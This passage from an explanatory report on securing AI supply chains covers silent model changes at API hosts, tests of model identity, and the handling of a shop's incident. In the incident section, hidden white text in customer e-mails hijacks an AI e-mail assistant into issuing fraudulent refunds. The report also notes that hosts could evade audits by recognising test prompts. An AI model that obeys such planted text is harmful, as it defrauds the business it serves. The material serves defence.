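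Routing is the least visible cause. A large service runs on many machines, and a customer's requests may not all reach the same kind. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A buyer who sent a few test prompts could easily have received only unaffected answers.

Some hosts run a model badly. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that Moonshot AI traced many complaints about poor benchmark scores to wrong settings for how the model picks its words. It also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* shows how much the host can affect an assistant that calls functions. In November 2025, the company sent the same 4,000 requests to each host of its Kimi K2 Thinking model. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,958 function calls,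 all in the correct format. On Chutes it made 3,657, and 17% of them were malformed. Another version of K2 made about half as many function calls on Nebius as on Moonshot's service. Moonshot competes with these hosts, but it published its script and half the test requests, so anyone can repeat much of the comparison.

For the shop, a model that reaches for functions twice as often is a different assistant, whatever its name.

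### What audits have found

Concern about changing models spread in 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) points out that these were openly different versions. The results therefore show what an announced update can break, but provide little evidence about silent changes.

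Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked the harder question of whether a host serves the model it advertises. In the summer of 2024 they collected answers from 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models at nine companies and compared them with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven differed by more than chance. Some were further from the original than a completely different model would have been. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The paper discloses this and adds that Together didn't see the results before publication.)

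Later audits tracked changes over time. The 2025 audit by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its most likely first tokens. A sudden, lasting shift in those probabilities suggests something has changed. The audit found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three in about 11 endpoint-years of observation, or about one per endpoint every four years. The other seven hosts had 34 in about 32 endpoint-years, or about one per endpoint every year.

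The changes in those figures aren't necessarily faults. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how a host turned tokens into text. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius wouldn't share details, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The 2026 study with Lalanne used a method that needs only the text of the answers, so it also works where a host doesn't reveal probabilities. The study followed 53 endpoints and found eight lasting changes in 23 days. One has a public explanation. According to its changelog, Together AI had redirected the name of an old Mistral model to an entirely different model with twice as many parameters. Customers who relied on the name without reading the changelog didn't know about the change.

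Unofficial resellers are much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints from three services that resell well-known models without documenting where they get them. Eleven endpoints failed an identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical questions through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. By contrast, Wang and colleagues tested nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter, which openly passes requests to many hosts, and all nine matched OpenAI's own service. The shop can avoid most of the risk of outright fakes by buying from the supplier or from a host that documents its source.

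### How to test whether two models are the same

Suppose the shop had instead rented Cedar from a cloud host. It can load the developer's original weights on a rented machine for an afternoon and use them as a reference. The simplest useful test, adapted from Wang and colleagues, compares which action the model chooses:

1. Write an e-mail to which several actions would be reasonable, such as a vague complaint about a late parcel.
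2. Send it 100 times to the reference and 100 times to the live service, with identical instructions and settings, and count the actions.
3. For each action, take the difference between the two shares and square it. The sum is the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Mix all 200 answers together, deal them at random into two groups of 100, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 1,000 times. These distances show what chance alone produces.
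5. If fewer than 5% of the random distances are as large as the real one, conclude that the two services behave differently.

| First action | Reference | Live service | Squared difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a refund | 20 | 40 | 0.0400 |
| Look up the order | 60 | 45 | 0.0225 |
| Pass to staff | 20 | 15 | 0.0025 |
| **Distance** | | | **0.0650** |

With these counts, the random distances average about 0.012, and only about 7 in 1,000 reach 0.065. The shop can be fairly confident that the live service differs, and it should stop refunds until it knows why. If it had sent the e-mail only 20 times to each and found the same shares, the result would not have been evidence of a difference, because chance alone would then produce an average distance of about 0.06.

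Wang and colleagues send 20 different requests 50 times each, which costs well under a dollar. Their test distinguished every pair among 36 open-weight models. Gao and colleagues instead compare the text of the answers character by character and shuffle in the same way.

If the test runs every day, a 5% threshold would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Repeating the test with fresh answers from both sides after each alarm, and acting only if it fails again, cuts that to about one.

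For Alder and Birch, the shop has no weights to use as a reference. It can compare today's answers with those it stored on the day of approval, which reveals a later change but not whether the shop got the right model to begin with.

A "different" result doesn't identify the cause. Wang and colleagues changed only the hidden instructions given to five models, in three ways each. The text comparison by Gao and colleagues flagged 10 of the 15 cases, sometimes over a single added space, while the comparison of actions flagged one. On nine real endpoints, the text comparison flagged eight and the comparison of actions flagged two, but nobody outside the hosts knows which result is closer to the truth. For detecting whether a host has swapped the model, comparing actions gives fewer false alarms. But a change in hidden instructions can also matter to the shop, so the shop should rerun its own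 test e-mails as well.

A compressed version of the same model is harder to detect than a different model. Gao and colleagues' test was much less likely to detect a change when it was only from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether cruder compression can be detected depends on the model and the prompts.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest host could recognize unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. This is harder if the test e-mails look like ordinary complaints. The host could also swap the model for only some requests. When Wang and colleagues sent half the requests to GPT-4o and half to the cheaper GPT-4o mini, their test did not detect the substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers the most robust solution to be secure hardware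 that can attest to the software it runs, but the host has to offer it.

A model can pass this test and still have a new weakness that an untested e-mail could exploit. The test only shows that the model behaves similarly on the chosen prompts, so it can't replace the attack tests.

It seems reasonable for the shop to test a host of open-weight models once a week, because changes happen about once a year and the daily refund cap limits the loss between tests. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that which hosts are good enough for a given task changes over time, which is another reason not to rely on the comparison made before purchase.

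### Pinned versions and their retirement

Pinning a model version protects the shop from planned updates until the supplier retires that version. A host can still compress the weights or add a filter without changing the version name.

Many buyers keep using old versions for as long as they can. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report that older Qwen and DeepSeek models stayed in use after their successors appeared, based on requests that passed through the researchers' company's service in late 2025. They suggest, plausibly, that a version is worth keeping once it has passed a buyer's own tests.

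Suppliers differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its documentation at least 60 days for public models, and Microsoft's Azure promised the same for generally available OpenAI models. Amazon's Bedrock service gave at least six months. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would retire GPT-4.5 Preview from its API, and switched it off three months later. Suppliers revise these terms and often give less notice for preview versions, so the shop should check the current page for its exact model.

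The shop's policy requires a new model to serve 5% of customers for two weeks and then 25% for two more, and the tests before that take perhaps another two. Sixty days' notice therefore leaves under three weeks to fix a failure or try another model. The shop should start on the day the notice arrives, and keep its second approved model, which comes from another supplier, in working order.

Each replacement model has to go through all the tests again, because a newer model can be less secure at a particular job. The old model may have resisted some attacks only because it was less capable, and a more capable one may follow an attacker's misleading rules more faithfully, as GPT-5 did. The new model may also respond differently to a warning in the shop's standing instructions that was worded for the old one.

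A new version of a model can have new weaknesses even if the average attack success rate hasn't changed. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 hostile e-mails work on the old Birch and 20 work on the new one, but only five work on both. The attack success rate is still 2%, but 15 e-mails now work that didn't before. The shop should look at each of those 15, because a fraudster needs only one e-mail that works.

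### An incident with the e-mail assistant

At 9:40 on a Tuesday, the assistant's refunds reach the $200 cap, which they normally don't reach in a whole day. The gateway alerts the engineer, who finds four refunds of $50 within 35 minutes. Each of the four e-mails claims that a parcel arrived broken, which can't be disproved from the order record. They also contain the same paragraph in white text, written to look like a note from the shop's returns department.

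The engineer switches off the refund function before investigating further. The cap has stopped the losses for today, but it resets at midnight. She also switches off account look-ups, because no cap limits how much personal information a hijacked assistant could reveal. The assistant can still draft replies, which staff now check and send.

**Switching to a fallback.** Going back to an earlier version helps only if the new version caused the problem. The shop had moved to a new version of Birch the week before, so the engineer sends the four e-mails to test copies of the old version, the new one and the approved second model, 50 times each. If the e-mails work only on the new version, she can return to the old one, as long as the supplier still offers it. The e-mails work on all three models, so switching won't help and staff handle damage claims themselves.

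**The engineer preserves the logs.** The full text of e-mails disappears after 30 days, so she copies the relevant e-mails to a store that nobody can edit, together with the model's raw answers, the function requests, the version name and the gateway's settings. She asks Birch's supplier to keep its records of the same requests. She doesn't ask the assistant to summarize the evidence, because it would have to read the attack again.

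A search of the older logs finds the white paragraph in seven more e-mails from the past three weeks. The fraudster had been testing it with at most one refund a day, which was too few to trigger the cap. The total loss is $550. The shop now also counts damage claims per week, which would have revealed the early tests.

The shop **notifies** the head of customer service first. It also sends a copy of the attack to the supplier, which may be able to protect its other customers. It tells the payment company too, in case the latest refunds can still be stopped. The logs show that the assistant opened only the senders' own accounts, so the incident is fraud and not a data leak. If the assistant had sent out another customer's address, the shop might have had to tell the regulator, and possibly that customer too.

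The engineer permanently adds the original e-mail to the test set and writes new versions with other excuses and other ways of hiding text. The shop then changes its software to remove invisible text before the model reads an e-mail and to send every damage claim to staff. Sending claims to staff matters more, because the fraudster can make his paragraph visible next time. When the new versions no longer produce refunds, the shop restores the assistant's refund function with a $10 limit, then returns the limit to $50 after two weeks without incident.

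## Do organizations follow these practices, and do they work?

The shop's pipeline is probably stricter than most companies' pipelines. Public code contains few signs of such checks, and surveys give conflicting figures for how many companies examine AI tools before using them. Researchers have barely begun to measure whether the checks prevent incidents.

### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced what happens to models after a scanner has warned about them. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026, and searched GitHub, the main public site for program code, for each model's exact name. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project, with 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories. They also looked in three other places:

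| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Newer models trained from flagged ones | 136 | 419 newer models |
| Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The researchers then studied how programmers use these models:

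1. They kept only Python files that weren't tests, which left 1,156 files from 817 repositories.
2. They replaced each flagged model's name with the same placeholder.
3. Software turned each file into a graph, a network showing which functions receive the model's name and which conditions control them.
4. A second program searched the graphs for the structures that recur most often, up to 50 for each toolkit, such as PyTorch or Keras.

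The search produced 809 patterns, which the researchers reduced to 195 by removing those contained in larger ones. In the simplest patterns, the code passes the model's name straight to a loading function. In others, it stores the name in a variable first, passes it through one of the project's own functions, or loads the model only under some condition. The conditions were practical, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. No pattern included a hash or signature check.

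### How far the findings reach

A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. The list includes YOLO11, a popular image model published by its developer, Ultralytics. The most-mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

Excluding tests and other programming languages also removed most of the 5,040 repositories. But some of the remaining use is real. A flagged model that judges whether a text sounds positive or negative appears in 449 repositories, including Activepieces, an automation tool that other people install.

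The method could easily have missed checks, so their absence from the results is weaker evidence than it appears. Before searching for patterns, Nguyen and colleagues removed every text value from the graphs except the model's name. Programmers pin a version by writing its identifier as a text value, so this step would have removed the pin. The search also kept only the most frequent patterns, so it might have missed hash comparisons if only one project in 50 made them.

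The researchers also examined 554 places where code loads a model in a way that could trigger the flagged problem, and judged 553 of them unsafe. In 48 cases the programmer had turned on trust_remote_code, a clear risk. But the count also includes code that only leaves out a safety setting. PyTorch and Keras now often apply their safety settings by default, so some of this code would be safer than the count implies.

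All the code in the study is public, and companies' private code may be better or worse. If the shop follows its pipeline, it checks Cedar before the files enter the registry, and the assistant's code just loads the approved copy. Someone who read only that code would conclude that the shop checks nothing. The study is therefore good evidence that warnings on a model hub don't keep flagged models out of other people's software, but it can't show how many companies check their models. The researchers also didn't look for actual attacks, and they say that a mention of a model doesn't prove that anyone ran it.

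### How people choose a model

There is little direct evidence on how buyers weigh popularity, documentation, licence and security against one another. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. The popular ones had longer descriptions, more code examples, and more links to program code and research papers. Good documentation may attract users, but developers also have more reason to document a model that is already popular. Buyers cannot tell from either explanation whether a model is secure.

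Reassuring labels seem to make people more comfortable loading models. The survey by Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had shared or loaded models how comfortable they would be running short pieces of code. Their average rating for loading a Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the code turned on "safe mode", and the number worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. Thirty-nine said they would feel more comfortable with a model from a hub that scans its files. The researchers hadn't told participants that the survey was about security, which makes the answers more natural, but they recruited through social media and personal contacts and call the results only indicative.

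However, when the same researchers uploaded two working attacks in the Skops format, Hugging Face labelled both "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format.

Programmers also increasingly leave such choices to AI. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which AI assistants had software to install. The assistant first opened a signature, a bill of materials or a similar record in only nine of them. The trials involved ordinary software rather than models, but there is little reason to expect more care with models. If the shop's engineer uses such an assistant, the pipeline should check whatever the assistant installs.

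### How many organizations check

The best sample comes from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), for which Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for managing AI's risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans.

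The wider habits these practices depend on are also uncommon. Only 15% of all businesses reviewed the security risks of their immediate suppliers, though 48% of large ones did. An interviewee at a medium-sized company said they had warned colleagues that a new customer database didn't support multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), but the company bought it anyway.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with 64% of organizations saying they assess the security of AI tools before deploying them (40% periodically and 24% only once). The share was 37% in the Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), but the two surveys questioned different groups of people, so some of the increase may come from who answered. The newer survey had 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries, and the earlier one had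 321.

The British and international figures differ partly because the samples do. Most British businesses are very small, while more than a third of the Forum's respondents were heads of information security, whose organizations are large enough to employ one. The survey questions also differed, and a small company that tells its staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot has a security practice for AI but hasn't assessed the tool. The British figure is the better guide for a company like the shop.

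Neither survey asked separately about scanning, signing, inventories or attack tests. The Forum's 64% could include organizations that only read a supplier's questionnaire and never tested the model with a hostile e-mail.

### Advice, laboratory results and incidents

Much of the advice on MLSecOps is based on the experience and opinions of the people who give it. For *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps* (2024), Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta searched academic papers and web pages for specific recommendations. Only 13 sources met their criteria, and 12 of those were web articles, some from companies such as Microsoft and Robust Intelligence that sell related products. The one academic source was an early paper on SecMLOps by two people who later worked on the case study described below.

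The review lists 15 risks and 27 recommended practices drawn from these sources. Nine of the 13 sources recommend monitoring models with metrics and logs, but only one recommends encrypting and signing them. These counts show how often advice is repeated, but not whether it works, and the review contains no data on incidents. The list is a reasonable checklist, although it predates most attacks on assistants that can call functions.

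In a 2026 case study funded by Canada's public research council, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of some defences on a system that detects pedestrians in street photographs. They attacked the system by corrupting its training data and by making small changes to the photographs with two methods, FGSM and DeepFool. They then compared an unprotected version with one that had four defences, such as training on altered photographs. The table gives the miss rate, roughly the share of clearly visible pedestrians that the system failed to detect, averaged over several levels of false alarms.

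| Condition | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Corrupted training data | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences helped a great deal under attack and did slight harm when there was no attack. They also raised the average time per photograph from 39 to 47 milliseconds, about a fifth, and security monitoring used 2.3 gigabytes of extra memory and 12–15% more processor time. Compressing the model recovered much of the lost speed.

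These results measure robustness in the laboratory, so they can't show whether a company using SecMLOps would have fewer incidents. The experiment also tests only a small part of the framework. Its four defences change how a model is trained, which a buyer of a finished model can't do, and it doesn't compare organizations with and without the framework's eight roles, its reviews or its release rules. In some tests, two of the defences by themselves did about as well as the whole set, or better. The evidence for defending a model during training is therefore stronger than the evidence for the framework as a whole.

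*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) reports less encouraging results from a pilot project that tried to make AI bills of materials more useful for security. The team found that a complete record didn't mean anyone understood the model's security, that many entries relied on publishers' statements nobody could verify, and that filling in the records by hand took too much work to do at scale. They concluded that a list of components can't show how those components combine to create a weakness. The pilot tested the quality of the records, and it too has no data on incidents.

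Better evidence would be hard to collect because serious incidents are rare. Suppose 2% of companies each year suffer an attack through a third-party model, and a set of checks halves that. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 2,300 companies with the checks and 2,300 without, more than twice the number of businesses in the British survey. Companies that adopt the checks probably also have better security in other ways, so even a clear difference might have another cause. Companies that monitor their models will also discover attacks that others miss, which could make the checks look harmful.

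The shop can at least measure some of its own controls by comparing its losses from hostile e-mails before and after a change to the refund rules, though it can't tell whether its pipeline has prevented a break-in.

### A new discipline or an old one

Sceptics can point out that much of MLSecOps is ordinary software supply-chain security. The attackers who altered LiteLLM stole publishing credentials, and the flaw in the transformers library was a programming mistake that an update fixed. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an earlier paper by the team that studied flagged models, analysed developers' discussions of security problems in AI projects and found that most were about ordinary software issues, even though the sample included discussions on Hugging Face. Calefato and colleagues likewise found that established security practices can deal with some of the risks on their list. They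 also found no shared definition of MLSecOps in their sources.

Supporters of a separate discipline can cite the same research. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* found that developers had few practical solutions for problems with models and data, and that existing solutions were often poor. Ordinary methods may look sufficient partly because people discuss the problems they know how to solve.

A programmer can run pip-audit to check a project's Python packages for known flaws, and GitHub's Dependabot sends warnings about new ones. Nguyen and colleagues found no comparable system that warns a programmer who loads a flagged model. Someone could build one by copying the existing tools, and the researchers recommend something similar. Patching is harder to copy, because a flaw in a package usually has a fixed version, but a backdoor in a model may survive in other models trained from it.

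Most of the ten steps in the shop's pipeline are ordinary DevSecOps work. Only the backdoor scan, the review of the chat template and the behaviour tests require some knowledge of how language models work. That is a good reason to train the engineer or hire a specialist for those tasks, but not to create a separate department. A company that trains its own models has a stronger case for a separate department because it must also protect its training data. For the many businesses that don't yet review their suppliers, the ordinary DevSecOps work is probably the better place to start.

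### Do strict checks drive staff to unapproved models?

A pipeline protects only the models that go through it. If approving Cedar takes six weeks, an employee may paste customers' e-mails into a free chatbot instead of waiting. Security staff call this unapproved use of AI "shadow AI." The World Economic Forum warns that too many controls can create friction. That friction could plausibly lead more employees to use unapproved AI.

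Shadow AI is common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarizes a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. More of them used free public tools (70%) than tools their employer provided (42%), and 44% admitted breaking their organization's rules on AI. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft has an interest in that result because it sells AI tools to employers, but the 2025 survey also found that unapproved use was common.

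None of these figures shows that strict checks are the cause. Staff may use a public chatbot because their employer offers nothing, because they already use it at home, or because no one told them the rules. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) attributes the problem to individuals adopting AI faster than organizations can govern it, which would happen even without checks. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded secret source code to a public chatbot, whereas the argument predicts that the restrictions would come first.

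Some indirect evidence suggests that people avoid inconvenient safeguards. Siddiq and colleagues report that few developers use the safer settings for loading models, because they worry about compatibility. A developer who turns off a setting that breaks a program might also avoid an approval process that delays a project, but nobody has tested this. A good test would compare how often similar teams in the same company use unapproved tools when some have a quick approval process and others have a slow one.

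The cost of shadow AI is also uncertain. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, in which one in five organizations had suffered a breach because of shadow AI. Breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organizations with a lot of it. But IBM sells security products, and organizations that lose track of their staff's AI tools may be careless in other ways that make breaches expensive.

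The shop can act before settling the question. It can give staff an approved chatbot under business terms from the start, so nobody needs a personal account while Cedar is in testing. It can also match the checks to the risk. A tool that summarizes public news might need only a named owner, an exact version and a check of the supplier's terms, which the engineer could finish in a day. An anonymous staff survey before the pipeline starts and another three months later would show whether personal account use had risen. If it had, the shop should ask staff which step they were avoiding and try to make that step faster before removing any check.
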